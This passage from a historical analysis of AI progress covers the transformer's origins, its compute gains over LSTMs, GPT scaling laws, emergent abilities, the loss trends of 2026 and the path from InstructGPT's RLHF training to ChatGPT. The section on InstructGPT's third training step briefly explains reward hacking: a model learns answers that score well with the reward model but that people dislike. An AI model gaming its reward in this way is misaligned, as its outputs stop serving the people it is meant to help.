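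Attention without recurrence came from *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, in which Ankur Parikh and three colleagues used it to judge whether one sentence follows from another. One of those colleagues, Jakob Uszkoreit, also proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention and began testing the idea, according to a note on contributions by Vaswani and colleagues. Łukasz Kaiser, another member of Vaswani's team, had worked on the Neural GPU, an earlier parallel design based on convolutions. Much of the relevant experience was therefore already inside one company, and outsiders could see only what had been published.

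The same note credits Shazeer with the scaling factor, the multiple heads and the method of marking positions. The other main change was to leave out recurrence entirely.

### The engineering

The transformer's success also depended on careful engineering. Kaiser and Aidan Gomez spent "countless long days" on a software library, tensor2tensor, that replaced the team's first code, "greatly improving results", according to the paper's note on contributions. In the chipmaker NVIDIA's write-up of a panel it hosted in 2024, Llion Jones, who had written that first code, recalled that the model got better when the team began removing pieces to see how much worse it would get.

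Training also needed care. The size of the corrections, called the learning rate, had to rise steadily for the first 4,000 steps and then fall in proportion to the inverse square root of the step number. One of the three anonymous reviewers in NIPS's published reviews of *Attention is All you Need* (2017) rebuilt the system to check it. The reviewer found that the schedule seemed to matter a great deal, and that plain gradient descent, which worked for LSTMs, seemed to fail here. Many settings appeared only in the code.

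Vaswani and colleagues also measured what happened when they changed one component at a time. They scored translations of their development data with BLEU, which measures how closely the short word sequences in a translation match those in human translations, on a scale up to 100. The standard version scored 25.8. With one head instead of eight it scored 24.9, without dropout 24.6, and with two layers instead of six 23.7. A different way of marking positions made almost no difference. None of these changes ruined the model, but each variant was trained with a recipe that already worked. An outsider who had guessed the right parts in 2016 could easily have trained them badly and concluded that the idea didn't work.

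### Translation scores and training time

The results for English to German were as follows. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models.

| System | BLEU | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| GNMT, Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Mixture of experts | 26.03 | 2.0 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| GNMT, ensemble | 26.30 | 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> |
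| ConvS2S, ensemble | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10<sup>19</sup> |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

The base model trained for 12 hours on eight GPUs, and the big one for three and a half days. The base model beat the single GNMT system with a seventh of the compute and the GNMT ensemble with about a fifty-fifth. The second ratio overstates the efficiency gain, because an ensemble uses a lot of extra compute to gain a point or two of BLEU.

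The English-to-French results are less clear. The base model scored 38.1, below all the older systems in the comparison. Vaswani and colleagues report the big model's score as 41.8 in the abstract and results table but 41.0 in the running text. Both figures are above the score of the best earlier single model (40.56), but only 41.8 is above that of the best ensemble (41.29).

Judged by its score alone, the transformer was hardly a capability jump. The best single-model result for English to German had risen from 24.6 in September 2016 to 26.03 in January 2017, when Shazeer and others published the mixture-of-experts system. At that pace, the best score would have reached 28.4 in August 2017, and the transformer reached it in June. Two results are weak evidence of a trend, but they suggest that someone who followed only the scores would have seen the transformer as a continuation of fast progress.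 The drop in the compute needed was much more unusual.

### What people expected

Parikh and colleagues' paper is the closest thing to an advance warning. On the four-step foresight test, it named the main ingredient and part of the combination about a year ahead, but it didn't predict a result in translation or give a date. An attentive observer in early 2017 might have gone further by noticing that ByteNet, the Neural GPU and Parikh's model all avoided recurrence, which made it reasonable to expect some parallel design to replace the LSTM soon. But because most of the visible effort was going into convolutions, the observer would naturally have expected the wrong design.

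Ashish Vaswani, who began working on the transformer in 2016, recalls in USC Viterbi's *USC Alumni Paved Path for ChatGPT* (2023) that he was looking for a single model for all kinds of data. Gomez said at the 2024 panel that this aim had been there "on day zero". Such memories are open to hindsight bias, but the 2017 paper gives them some support, since it ends with a plan to extend the transformer to "images, audio and video". According to Uszkoreit, the team had started on images and video by that August. They named the direction correctly but didn't predict a measurable result or give a date.

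The three NIPS reviewers were positive to varying degrees. The one who had rebuilt the system called the paper "a clear accept" and expected it to affect language processing almost instantly. This reviewer wrote that none of the techniques was "strikingly novel" in itself, but that making the combination work was "a major achievement". The second reviewer liked the design and the scores but found parts of the mathematics undefined and wanted a test on long sentences, which was fair because the authors claimed an advantage with distant words. The third wrote a short, friendly summary and hoped for a more detailed version. All three judged the paper as work on language, mainly translation, and none mentioned images or sound.

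Even Shazeer did not foresee the importance of transfer learning, which he said in the interview with The Batch had "very pleasantly surprised" him. Transfer learning means training one model at great expense and then adapting it cheaply to many tasks, and it is how most people came to use transformers.

### How much compute the transformer saved

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is how many times more compute the old method needs to match its performance. If an LSTM needs 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP to reach a certain error and a transformer needs 10<sup>17</sup>, the gain is 8. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked whether the gain stays the same as models grow.

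They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component to see how much it contributes. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they swapped newer components for older ones and measured how much more compute the model needed. A newer way of marking positions cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, a newer activation function by 1.17, and moving the normalisation step earlier in each layer by 1.87. Replacing plain gradient descent with AdamW, a variant of Adam, cut it by a factor of 1.67. Different learning-rate schedules changed the result by less than 5 percent.

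Multiplied together, these gains and the gain from switching from an LSTM to an early-style transformer should have come to a factor of 21.7, but a direct comparison between the LSTM and a modern transformer gave only 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that old components do worse in a modern system than in the systems they were designed for. If so, removing one part at a time exaggerates how much each part contributes.

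The team next trained both designs at many sizes on text from the web, with transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million. They measured the loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, which even very small models can reach, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

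The gap grows because transformers improve faster than LSTMs as compute increases. Gundlach and colleagues subtracted 1.9 from the loss to account for the error that no model can avoid. They found that the remainder was proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.093 for transformers and −0.067 for LSTMs. With these exponents, the gain roughly doubles for every tenfold increase in compute, reaching a factor of about 77 at 2017 compute levels. Extending this trend to 1.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, their figure for 2023, gives a gain of 352 for switching from LSTMs to an early-style transformer. The 352 isn't strictly comparable with the 7.9, which refers to a modern transformer.

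A researcher with a small budget would therefore have underestimated the transformer, and might even have preferred the LSTM, which can be more efficient at very small scales. Small trials can miss most of the difference between two designs or rank them in the wrong order, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to use them to detect promising combinations. In this case, the transformer's promise would still have been visible, because a nearly eightfold saving is striking and the advantage was obvious on eight GPUs in 2017.

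The evidence that the gain grows is stronger than the evidence for its size in 2023. The curves fit the measurements closely, and in 2021 Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol also found that transformers improve faster with compute than LSTMs on speech data. But the largest transformer measured probably used around 2 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, based on the usual estimate of six operations per parameter and token. The 2023 figure extrapolates to about 65,000 times that compute. Even the figure of 77 probably involves some extrapolation, because the 2017 base model used 3.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP.

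Small errors in the exponents have very large effects over such a distance. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that all the improvements they considered, including the transformer, together gave a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. When they changed the difference between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction, while holding the curve to their measurement at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. With a looser method, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. They also trained on stretches of only 128 tokens, which may understate the transformer's advantage, since the transformer handles distant words better.

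For comparison, they cite an earlier estimate of 60 for the transformer, which they attribute to *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). But Ho and colleagues' own estimate is 7.2, with a 95 percent interval from 3.3 to 45.7. The 60 probably comes from a figure of 61 that Ho and colleagues quote from Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who in 2020 compared the transformer with a translation system from 2014. That comparison includes three years of other improvements, so it doesn't isolate the transformer's effect.

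The disagreement is therefore larger than it looks. At 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, Ho and colleagues put the gain at 6.6, with an upper limit of 28.2, while Gundlach's team put it at 352. Much of the difference comes from the methods. Ho and colleagues fitted a formula to published results from 103 transformers and 127 other models, and trained no models themselves for this estimate. The formula assumed that a transformer lowers the loss by the same percentage at every scale, so it could hardly have found a gain that grows steeply with compute. Published results are also a poor guide to how a very large LSTM would have done, because hardly anyone trained one. The controlled experiments are better evidence that the gain grows, but 352 is best read as a sign that the gain became large, perhaps several hundredfold.

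### Did the transformer win because it suited the chips?

Some ideas succeed because they suit existing chips and software, even when a rival idea is no worse. This is called the hardware lottery. Neural networks are the standard example of an idea that struggled at first and succeeded later, since backpropagation had to wait decades for cheap parallel chips. If the transformer succeeded in 2017 because it suited existing hardware, the best way to foresee it would have been to ask which designs GPUs could run fastest.

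There is good evidence that the chips mattered. In August 2017 Uszkoreit called the transformer "a much better fit for modern machine learning hardware" and said it could train up to ten times faster. The hardware also shaped the attention formula. Bahdanau's attention compared words with a small neural network, which had worked better in large models than unscaled dot products. But Vaswani and colleagues chose dot products because fast code for matrix multiplication already existed, then added a scaling factor to correct their weakness in large models.

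The compute figures in "Attention Is All You Need" can't separate the transformer's efficiency per operation from its better use of the chips. The paper estimates FLOP by multiplying training time by the number of chips and the speed of each chip, which overstates the arithmetic done by a recurrent network that leaves a GPU half idle. Gundlach and colleagues compared the computation itself and found that an LSTM still needed 7.9 times as much as a transformer at small scale. The LSTM would probably have lost even on a chip that ran both designs equally well. ConvS2S also suggests that the transformer didn't win only because it suited the hardware. It too was built for parallel processing, yet the base transformer beat it by two points with about a third of the compute.

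The chips may have had a slower effect that is harder to measure. Once the transformer was faster to train, few people had a reason to look for better LSTM settings. Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on how to scale up LSTMs, whereas the field spent years learning to scale up transformers. They acknowledge that better settings might narrow the gap between the two.

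## Large language models from 2018 to 2020: a forecast made from scaling laws

Between June 2018 and May 2020, OpenAI trained three language models of nearly the same design, GPT-1, GPT-2 and GPT-3, each more than ten times larger than the one before. GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions and add numbers, although nobody had trained it specifically for these tasks. Four months before it appeared, researchers at OpenAI had published a formula for calculating a model's error from the compute used to train it. But the formula did not predict what a model with that error would be able to do.

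### The ingredients of GPT-2 and GPT-3

| Model | Date | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | 117 million | about 7,000 unpublished books |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 8 million web pages |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens, mostly from the web |

All three are transformers that learned by predicting the next token. This idea is much older than the transformer. In 1948, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used statistics to predict the next piece of an English text.

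The models were trained on text that people had written for other reasons. For GPT-2, Alec Radford and colleagues collected pages from links on the forum Reddit that had a score of at least three, so Reddit's users had done the quality control for free. Most of GPT-3's text came from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web, after OpenAI had filtered out the lowest-quality text.

The other two ingredients were large clusters of GPUs and the money to use them. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a single machine with eight GPUs. In July 2019 Microsoft invested a billion dollars in OpenAI, which trained GPT-3 on a Microsoft cluster. At six operations per parameter per token, training GPT-3 required 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, about 95,000 times as much as the base transformer of 2017.

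### Learning from examples in the prompt

GPT-1 needed further training on labelled examples of each new task. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues instead put the examples in GPT-3's prompt, the text that the model continues. A prompt might contain several solved sums and end with an unsolved one. The model's parameters don't change, but the most plausible continuation of a list of correct sums is another correct answer.

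GPT-3 answered 34 percent of three-digit addition problems correctly without examples, 66 percent with one example and 80 percent with dozens. Brown and colleagues searched the training text for 2,000 of the test sums and found only 17, so the model can't simply have memorised the answers. Many of its wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests it was calculating.

Translation improved too. GPT-2 scored 5 BLEU from English to French, while GPT-3 scored 32.6 with examples in the prompt. The large transformer Google trained specifically for translation in 2017 still did better, at about 41.

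### How the error falls with compute

This error is called the loss. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If "chocolate" gets 5 percent, the loss for that token is −ln 0.05, or about 3.0, and if it gets 10 percent, the loss is about 2.3. The model's loss on a long text that it didn't see in training is the average over all the tokens in that text, also known as log-perplexity.

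In December 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition on increasingly large datasets. In every field the error followed a power law over a wide range, which means that each doubling of the data cut it by about the same percentage. The cut was about 20 percent for image recognition but less than 5 percent for models that predict words. Better network designs lowered the error but did not seem to change how fast it fell as the data grew. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of transformers and LSTMs later contradicted this finding.

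Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI did the same for transformers in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (January 2020). They varied the number of parameters from under a thousand to 1.5 billion, and found power laws for model size, data and compute. The law for compute, assuming the best choice of model size, is:

L = (C<sub>0</sub> / C)<sup>0.050</sup>

The scaling law is L = (C<sub>0</sub>/C)<sup>0.050</sup>, where L is the loss, C is the training compute and C<sub>0</sub> is a constant of about 2.7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. Ten times more compute lowers the loss by 11 percent, since 10<sup>−0.050</sup> ≈ 0.89. For example, a loss of 3.0 falls to 2.67, and the typical probability of the correct token rises from 5 to 6.9 percent. Halving the loss would take about a million (2<sup>20</sup>) times more compute.

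This is a poor return, but a company could calculate it before spending the money. The formula gives a loss of 1.76 for GPT-3's compute, and the curve Brown and colleagues fitted to their own results gives about 1.73. The trend had continued through another hundredfold increase in compute. Kaplan and colleagues could not be sure it would continue much further. They noticed that two of their formulas contradict each other at about 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, less than three times GPT-3's compute, so at least one had to fail near there. They estimated that this compute figure could be off by a factor of ten in either direction.

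Part of the practical advice in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" turned out to be wrong. The paper recommended spending most additional compute on a larger model, so that ten times more compute would mean 5.5 times more parameters but only 1.8 times more text. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat a model with 280 billion that was trained with the same compute on much less text. By this standard GPT-3 was far too big for its dataset, and OpenAI could have trained a better model for the same money.

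### Believers and sceptics

Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, was the earliest prominent believer in scaling. In a conference talk in December 2014, he said that with a big dataset and a very big neural network, "success is guaranteed". Dario Amodei has said that he wrote "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis" in 2017, while at OpenAI, but he didn't publish it at the time, so it is weak evidence. *AI and Compute*, which Amodei and Danny Hernandez published in May 2018, showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012. They thought this trend could well continue and advised preparing for much more capable systems.

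OpenAI named the full combination of ingredients a month later, when it announced GPT-1. It noted that it had trained the model on one eight-GPU machine and a few thousand books, and that better next-word prediction went along with better results on other tasks. There was therefore a lot of room to improve results with more compute and data. This gives a lead time of eight months for GPT-2 and almost two years for GPT-3, but OpenAI set no target or date. Kaplan and colleagues published a result that others could check, but only for loss, and several of them were already working on GPT-3.

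The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen began the essay "The Scaling Hypothesis" in May 2020 in response to GPT-3, although it is often remembered as a prediction of that model. Branwen argued that simply training larger networks on more data would keep producing more sophisticated behaviour, and that most of the field was failing to take this seriously. The essay is better evidence of foresight about the models that followed than about GPT-3.

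Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, disagreed. In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (January 2020), he listed simple prompts that GPT-2 completed absurdly. He argued that it had learned which words go together without learning how the world works, and that researchers needed a different approach. In October 2020, Yann LeCun, whose convolutional networks AlexNet had built on, compared scaling up language models to trying to reach the Moon by building planes that fly higher.

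Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a more specific prediction. In *Climbing towards NLU*, which they presented in July 2020, they argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning. To illustrate this, they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they wrote that the problem was beyond "any pure LM". GPT-3, published some six weeks earlier, got every two-digit addition right when its prompt included examples. This shows that their argument was a bad guide to what a larger model could do, though it doesn't settle the philosophical question about meaning.

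The sceptics were right about some of GPT-3's weaknesses. It got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right, and such models needed further training, such as the instruction tuning behind the chatbots of 2022, to become convenient to use. The believers had not predicted which tasks a larger model would master.

### Emergent abilities

GPT-3's arithmetic shows that the loss was a poor guide to performance on particular tasks. A smaller 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit sums right about half the time and scored below 10 percent on all harder arithmetic. The full model got 80 percent of three-digit additions right. The loss fell smoothly between the two versions, as the formula implied.

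*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected dozens of similar cases. It defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On one set of arithmetic tasks, GPT-3 models rose above chance at about 2 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10<sup>23</sup>. The threshold for one family of models therefore would not have predicted the threshold for another.

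Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo offered a simpler explanation in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Scoring that gives no partial credit can make steady improvement look like a sudden leap. Suppose three successively larger models get each digit of a five-digit answer right 50, 70 and 90 percent of the time. Their chances of getting all five digits right are 3 percent (0.5<sup>5</sup>), 17 percent and 59 percent. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct answers, the leaps in its arithmetic largely disappeared. They also found that over 92 percent of the apparently emergent abilities in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, occurred with two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

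This explains many of the leaps, but they can still be harmful. A sum is wrong if one digit is wrong, and a computer attack fails if its last step fails. Giving partial credit on tests could provide early warning of such an ability, if someone thinks to test for it.

Later research has not settled the matter. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found that on some tasks models stayed at chance level until their loss fell below a threshold, even when the scoring gave partial credit. The same year, Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models directly on a task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without such training. In some cases this worked for models with up to four times more compute. In 2025 Nicholas Lourie and colleagues reviewed attempts to predict task scores from loss and found that only 39 percent of the tasks followed a predictable curve. OpenAI's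 predictions for GPT-4 in 2023 also had mixed results. It accurately predicted the loss from models with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, and it predicted performance well on a set of programming problems. But it also reported a task on which scores had fallen as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) concludes that specific abilities can appear unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are and don't yet know whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. Its example is that models suddenly became much better at adding large numbers when people prompted them to work step by step. That leap came from a new way of using the models, so a law relating loss to training compute could not have predicted it.

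### The loss record of 2026

Companies usually keep their loss figures secret, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), hoping that developers would adopt loss as a shared measure for safety standards. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculate that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

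Neither rate is what the 2020 formula would suggest. Bengio and colleagues report that the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, which by the formula should cut the loss by about 8 percent a year. Starting from 0.9, roughly where OpenAI's models stood in 2024 and 2025, the two measured rates come to about 2 and 17 percent. The comparison is rough, because the formula describes web text and OpenAI didn't use five times more compute for each year's model. But it shows why a scaling law can't date future improvements on its own. The law predicts the benefit of more compute for a fixed method, but doesn't predict how much compute a company will use or when it will find a better method.

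Better methods probably explain much of the speed of recent progress, at least at Anthropic. McCandlish, who now works there, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, many of them far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report by 机器之心.

The sevenfold figure also needs some caution. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the bend in the curve is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. Anthropic's figures, as 机器之心 reports them, show a gentler bend. On a different test text, the loss of its released models fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, and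 then to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, the strongest model it had released by early December 2026. The loss fell faster per year in the second period, but less than twice as fast. The acceleration seems real, but its size may be specific to OpenAI.

Loss has also become a less complete measure of ability. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their scores on an index of many benchmarks as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers after it has learned to predict text. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores only 137. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still considers loss an excellent way to forecast how strong a model will be right after it learns to predict text, but loss by design leaves out everything the model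 learns later.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measures how much progress is not reflected in the loss for models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those trained to reason, models with the same loss still improved over time, about half as fast as the best models did. The estimate ranges from 35 to 75 percent and may not hold for models whose parameters are private. If it does, someone who tracked only the loss would have missed about half of recent progress.

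### What the training would have cost earlier

Scaling laws make compute look like the scarce ingredient, and one way to check is to price the same training run in different years. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* does this for a model that needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, in today's dollars:

| Year | Hardware | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC, an early electronic computer | $9 × 10<sup>21</sup> |
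| 2012 | Titan, then the largest supercomputer | $12 billion |
| 2026 | rented Nvidia H100 chips | $105 million |

The 1946 figure is about 70 million times the world's annual output. MIT FutureTech concludes that efficient hardware was the main constraint for most of the past 70 years, and that many of the essential ideas existed before the hardware needed to use them. Cheaper computers also brought the internet and its text, and had they come earlier, researchers would have learned sooner which ideas were worth pursuing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a reason to take this last point seriously, which is that many improved algorithms, like the transformer, show their full benefit only in large training runs.

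The argument is convincing for 1946 or 1990 but weaker for the years just before GPT-3. GPT-3 needed about a 320th of the compute in this estimate, so at Titan's price for compute it would have cost about $38 million in 2012, which a large technology company could have afforded. But the transformer had not been invented in 2012. An equally good LSTM would have needed 7 times more compute by Ho and colleagues' estimate of the transformer's advantage, or 352 times more by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate, which raises the price to about $270 million or $13 billion. The higher figure is an extrapolation, but the calculation suggests that the transformer may have done as much as cheaper chips to make GPT-3 affordable.

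By 2019 the scarcest ingredient was probably the willingness to spend. MIT FutureTech estimates that investment in training compute grew by a factor of 1.5 a year until 2012 and has grown by a factor of 4.3 a year since. Google had invented the transformer, designed its own AI chips and had more text than almost anyone. Yet OpenAI, a much smaller organisation that needed Microsoft's money, trained GPT-3 before Google trained a comparable model.

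## Chatbots in 2022: instruction tuning, human ratings and a free website

GPT-3 could do many tasks, but people had to word their prompts carefully. If they typed a plain question, the model might respond with more questions, because web pages often list several in a row. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a free website where anyone could ask a question in ordinary words and get an answer. More than a million people tried it within five days. OpenAI's staff had expected far fewer, partly because most of the technology was already familiar to them.

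OpenAI made ChatGPT by post-training GPT-3.5, an updated version of GPT-3. Post-training means training a language model further after it has learned to predict text. OpenAI used example answers written by people and a method for learning which answers people prefer. It then added a chat window and made the chatbot free to use.

By 2022, learning from human preferences was five years old. Paul Christiano and colleagues used it in 2017 to train simulated robots and programs that play Atari games. It suits tasks that people can judge more easily than they can define. In 2020 Nisan Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries. People chose the better of two summaries of the same text, and a model learned from their choices. Researchers call the method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

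### InstructGPT's three training steps

ChatGPT's predecessor, InstructGPT, came out in January 2022. It was OpenAI's first use of RLHF on a wide range of requests instead of a single task. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained it in three steps with the help of about 40 contractors.

The first step used about 13,000 prompts. The contractors wrote good answers to some of them, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. OpenAI's customers rarely gave GPT-3 plain instructions, so the contractors had to invent the first prompts. Once an early version of InstructGPT was online, its users supplied most of the rest.

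The second step produced a reward model, a separate network that predicts how much people will like an answer. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers from best to worst. Ranking four answers gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. The reward model gives every answer a score *r*, and its loss for one prompt is the average over all pairs of

−ln σ(r<sub>preferred</sub> − r<sub>other</sub>), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−x</sup>)

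The function σ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer. The loss is small when the reward model gives a high probability to the answer the contractor chose.

Suppose a contractor ranks four answers from best to worst as A, B, C, D, and the reward model scores them 2.0, 0.5, 1.0 and −1.0 respectively. These scores put B and C in the wrong order.

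| Pair, preferred answer first | Difference in score | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| A and C | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| A and D | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| B and C | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| B and D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| C and D | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |

The average loss is 0.31, and the pair in the wrong order accounts for more than half of it. Training therefore pushes B's score up and C's down. Swapping the two scores would lower the loss to 0.23.

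The third step needed no further human ratings. The model from the first step answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model only approximates human taste, a language model can learn to write answers that score well but people dislike. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the score that grows as the model moves away from its first-step behaviour. If an answer scores 2.0 and the model has become 20 times more likely to write it than it was after the first step, the penalty is the natural logarithm of 20, about 3, multiplied by a penalty rate. With a rate of 0.1, the reward falls by 0.3 to 1.7.

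The penalty has only a limited effect. In its launch post for ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) admitted that the chatbot was often too wordy, partly because the people who rated its answers had preferred long ones.

### A small tuned model against GPT-3

Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, the contractors preferred InstructGPT in 85 percent of comparisons. GPT-3 did better with a prompt designed to make it follow instructions, but the contractors still preferred InstructGPT 71 percent of the time. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the given text, InstructGPT made things up 21 percent of the time and GPT-3 did so 41 percent of the time.

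Ouyang and colleagues checked two of the obvious objections to this test. The contractors who judged the answers had also supplied the training ratings, so the model might have learned just their personal tastes. But a second group, who had produced no training data, preferred InstructGPT about as often. The test prompts also came from InstructGPT users, which put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but prompts that customers had written for GPT-3 gave similar results.

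The preference is harder to interpret, because raters may prefer a small model that answers the question to a large one that knows much more but rambles. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. The third training step also lowered scores on several benchmarks for reading comprehension and translation, until the team mixed ordinary web text back into the training. Someone who tracked only those benchmarks would have seen no progress or a small decline.

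Public datasets were also a poor guide because their tasks differed from what OpenAI's customers asked for, and outsiders couldn't see those customers' prompts as OpenAI could. Other researchers had already tuned language models on large collections of academic tasks phrased as instructions. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on two of these collections, FLAN and T0, with about a million examples each. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78 percent of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79 percent. The academic tasks were mostly ones that a computer can mark, such as classification and short questions. Those made up only about 18 percent of what customers asked for, while some 57 percent of their prompts asked for brainstorming or open-ended writing.

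### Parts that others already had

The idea of a chatbot based on a large language model predates 2022. John Schulman, who led the work on ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Google had published papers on two, Meena and LaMDA. He remembered them as good at conversation but built more for fun, such as playing a persona, than for work such as tidying up a program. In 2021 Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, proposed using a helpful, honest and harmless text assistant as a test case for AI safety, and in April 2022 it described one trained with human feedback. OpenAI had also built WebGPT, which answered questions using a web browser. Schulman, who worked on it, noticed that people usually want to ask follow-up questions, so he thought the next version should hold a conversation.

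Software developers had some of the parts too. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on making models do what users want, said in Heaven (2023), *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that "the same basic models" had been on OpenAI's developer interface for almost a year. This is true of the underlying language model but less so of the full training method. VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* quotes Scale AI, a company through which OpenAI had hired contractors, on how two of the developer models differed. The older one, davinci-002, had learned only from human-written answers and highly rated samples. Its successor, davinci-003, was trained with reinforcement learning and was new when ChatGPT appeared.

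Schulman thought that an outsider able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 might have built something fairly close to ChatGPT, though not easily. The outsider would have needed several rounds in which people corrected the model's own answers, rather than one round of training on human-written answers, because a model has trouble matching text it would never have produced itself. He also said that adding a chat window to an instruction-following model that OpenAI released shortly before ChatGPT would have come "decently close".

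### A jump in ability or in use

ChatGPT's early growth is evidence of a jump in use. It reached a million users in five days, while Facebook needed ten months, according to Kahn (2023) in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, a *Fortune* article. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) estimates that ChatGPT had 800 million monthly users by November 2025. That is probably too low, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given the same figure for weekly users a month earlier.

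Schulman told Heaven that ChatGPT did not differ substantially from earlier models on standard benchmarks, and Leike said it was not fundamentally more capable. But both thought it had improved in ways that benchmarks don't measure. It was better at guessing what a user meant, and users could correct it by replying. Liam Fedus, who also worked on ChatGPT, said that adding conversations to the training data helped a great deal.

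OpenAI's launch post has an example of the difference. Asked about Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015, InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway. OpenAI chose this example, and the post contains no scores to show how typical it was.

Whether ability jumped therefore depends on the measure and the date. Measured by human preference, it did jump, since people preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT to those from a GPT-3 model more than a hundred times its size. But OpenAI released InstructGPT ten months before the public took notice. The step from InstructGPT to ChatGPT seems to have brought a smaller gain in ability and a huge increase in use.

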